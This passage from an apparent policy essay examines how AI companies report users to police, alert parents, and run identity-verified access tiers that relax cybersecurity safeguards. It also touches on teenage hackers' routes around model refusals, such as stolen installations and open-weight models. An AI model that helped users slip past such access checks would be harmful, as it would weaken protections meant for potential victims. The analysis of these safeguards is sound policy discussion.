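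Parents might not hear about more serious problems either, even though parental alerts are meant to cover them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Extending the alerts to hacking would therefore not guarantee that a parent finds out in time.

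An AI company could also interrupt the user without reporting anyone. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, much as reThink does. A version for hacking could link to Cyber Choices and let the teenager decide whether to make contact.

### The argument over when to tell the police

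The debate in 2026 was mostly about a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in February. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), but the company didn't tell the police until after the shooting.

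O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government why the company had not reported the account. Staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a report. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it were discovered now.

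The letter also disclosed that the perpetrator had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the perpetrator's name became public. A ban therefore may not keep a dangerous user away, and it doesn't alert anyone outside the company. The Logic reported that Canadian ministers threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change its practices.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every five million weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure. The number therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI's practice has changed, or how many of the reported people were dangerous. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be more useful if it included how many of the reported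 people were dangerous.

Anthropic has also reported users. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, counts two such reports within six weeks in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. The other involved an alleged threat against the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users.

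Supporters of earlier reporting can point to Tumbler Ridge, where the company knew about the account eight months beforehand. A company that waits for a named target and a date will report very late. The main argument against earlier reporting is the base-rate example. A lower threshold catches more dangerous people, but it also sends the police more reports about people who were writing fiction or venting, and officers who receive many false reports may take the next one less seriously.

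The argument for early reporting is weaker for most hacking. A booter attack on a gamer is a nuisance that ends within hours, so missing one does far less harm than missing a planned shooting. But an attack on a hospital can put patients in danger, so a provider could reasonably treat a credible plan for one as it treats a threat of violence.

### When the flagged user is a child

The best reason to tell someone about a young hacker is that they might get help early. A provider may see the first attempt long before the police do, and could in principle refer the teenager to Cyber Choices.

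If 1 in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 100 million underage users asked for help with an attack, that would be 100,000 children worldwide. Even if only a small share of them lived in Britain, referring them could overwhelm Cyber Choices, which took about 1,000 referrals in total between 2017 and 2025. Many of the children would have lost interest by the time an officer contacted them.

A report to the police can also harm a child by putting their name on a police system because of something they typed, perhaps before they committed any offence. This risks both labelling and net-widening.

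Privacy is a harder issue for teenagers than for adults. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI said in September 2025 it would "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". That is easy to defend when a child's life is at risk but harder when the risk is a crashed game, especially since a reviewer would also read anything a 14-year-old had told the chatbot about loneliness or family.

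Reports to police may also discourage honest questions. A child whose game account has been stolen has a good reason to ask how people steal accounts. If classmates believe that such questions bring a police visit, the child may ask on a hacking forum instead. This is an inference, but some of the forum members Dupont and colleagues studied found local models more attractive because they feared the police.

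A provider could avoid much of this harm by reserving police reports for danger to life or a serious attack in progress, and otherwise letting the model tell the teenager where to get help. Notifying parents is a middle option that leaves no police record, and a parent knows the child better than a reviewer does. But some parents would overreact, and a teenager who expects a notice can unlink the account or open another.

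### Identity checks that unlock security work

Providers also use identity checks to give some users more help. Security professionals need to analyse malware and test systems for weaknesses, but ordinary safeguards often block this work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (now Daybreak Access) and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax some safeguards for vetted users. The table compares what individuals can get, based on OpenAI's help pages and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

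| | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Anthropic: Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| What applicants provide | A paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key | A paid plan, a photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of their security work |
| What approval unlocks | Fewer refusals of security requests on some models | Work such as malware analysis, incident response and confirming weaknesses |
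| What stays blocked | Requests that seem offensive, abusive or too ambiguous | Denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious aim, among others |
| After a rejection | Support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it | Applicants can try again after seven days |

Both companies have more permissive tiers for organisations. Anthropic's Red Team Access, for example, covers authorised attacks on systems and the development of attack tools. A small testing firm may need to show a year-old business registration, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference.

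Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes a government ID. The security key protects against a criminal taking over an approved account. The login secret can't leave the physical key, so a stolen password isn't enough. This is a realistic worry, since the hacker in Addis Ababa had a collection of stolen Claude installations and the French-speaking activist used stolen access keys. For similar reasons, Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

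Identity checks can still approve the wrong person. The man arrested in Seoul had spent three years carrying out mock attacks for a security company, so his application might have been convincing. If the provider had approved him, though, it would have known his name, which could have deterred him or led the police to him sooner.

The checks can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI admitted that its verification process had a technical problem. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and asked them to apply again, without promising to approve them.

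### Do the gates keep out future defenders?

OpenAI doesn't approve anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18. That would exclude at least the 61 percent of people referred to Cyber Choices who were under 16, though many of them have exactly the interest the security industry wants. Anthropic requires a paid plan and a government ID, which are also obstacles for a 15-year-old with no income, and none of its higher tiers accepts individuals.

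The companies say they use these checks because the same capabilities help attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that asking for identification and professional details won't prevent all misuse, but argues that it reduces the risk enough to offer more powerful tools to more defenders. By this reasoning, the checks widen access as well as restrict it, because without them the company might refuse everyone. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand the company's programme.

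A teenager without access can still use Anthropic's ordinary models, which the company says can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. A beginner needs little more than that. Defense Access is also open to independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, so being self-taught doesn't rule someone out. The age limit mostly affects a small group of advanced teenagers, such as a 16-year-old who enters competitions and wants to take malware apart. These teenagers are the most likely to become defenders soon, but a few of them could also do serious damage if given a model with fewer safeguards. The Osaka student accused of taking millions of records from Kaikatsu Club, for example, was 17 when police served the warrant.

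Supervised access might suit this group better than either unrestricted access or refusal. A school or competition organiser could apply on the teenagers' behalf, get their parents' consent, and limit the extra help to known practice platforms. The provider would then have the word of an adult who knows them, which a passport check doesn't provide. Anthropic already lets universities and nonprofits apply as organisations, though a scheme like this would need rules for minors. Without such a scheme, a talented 16-year-old whose requests the model keeps refusing can download an open-weight model and work with no safeguards and no adult involved.
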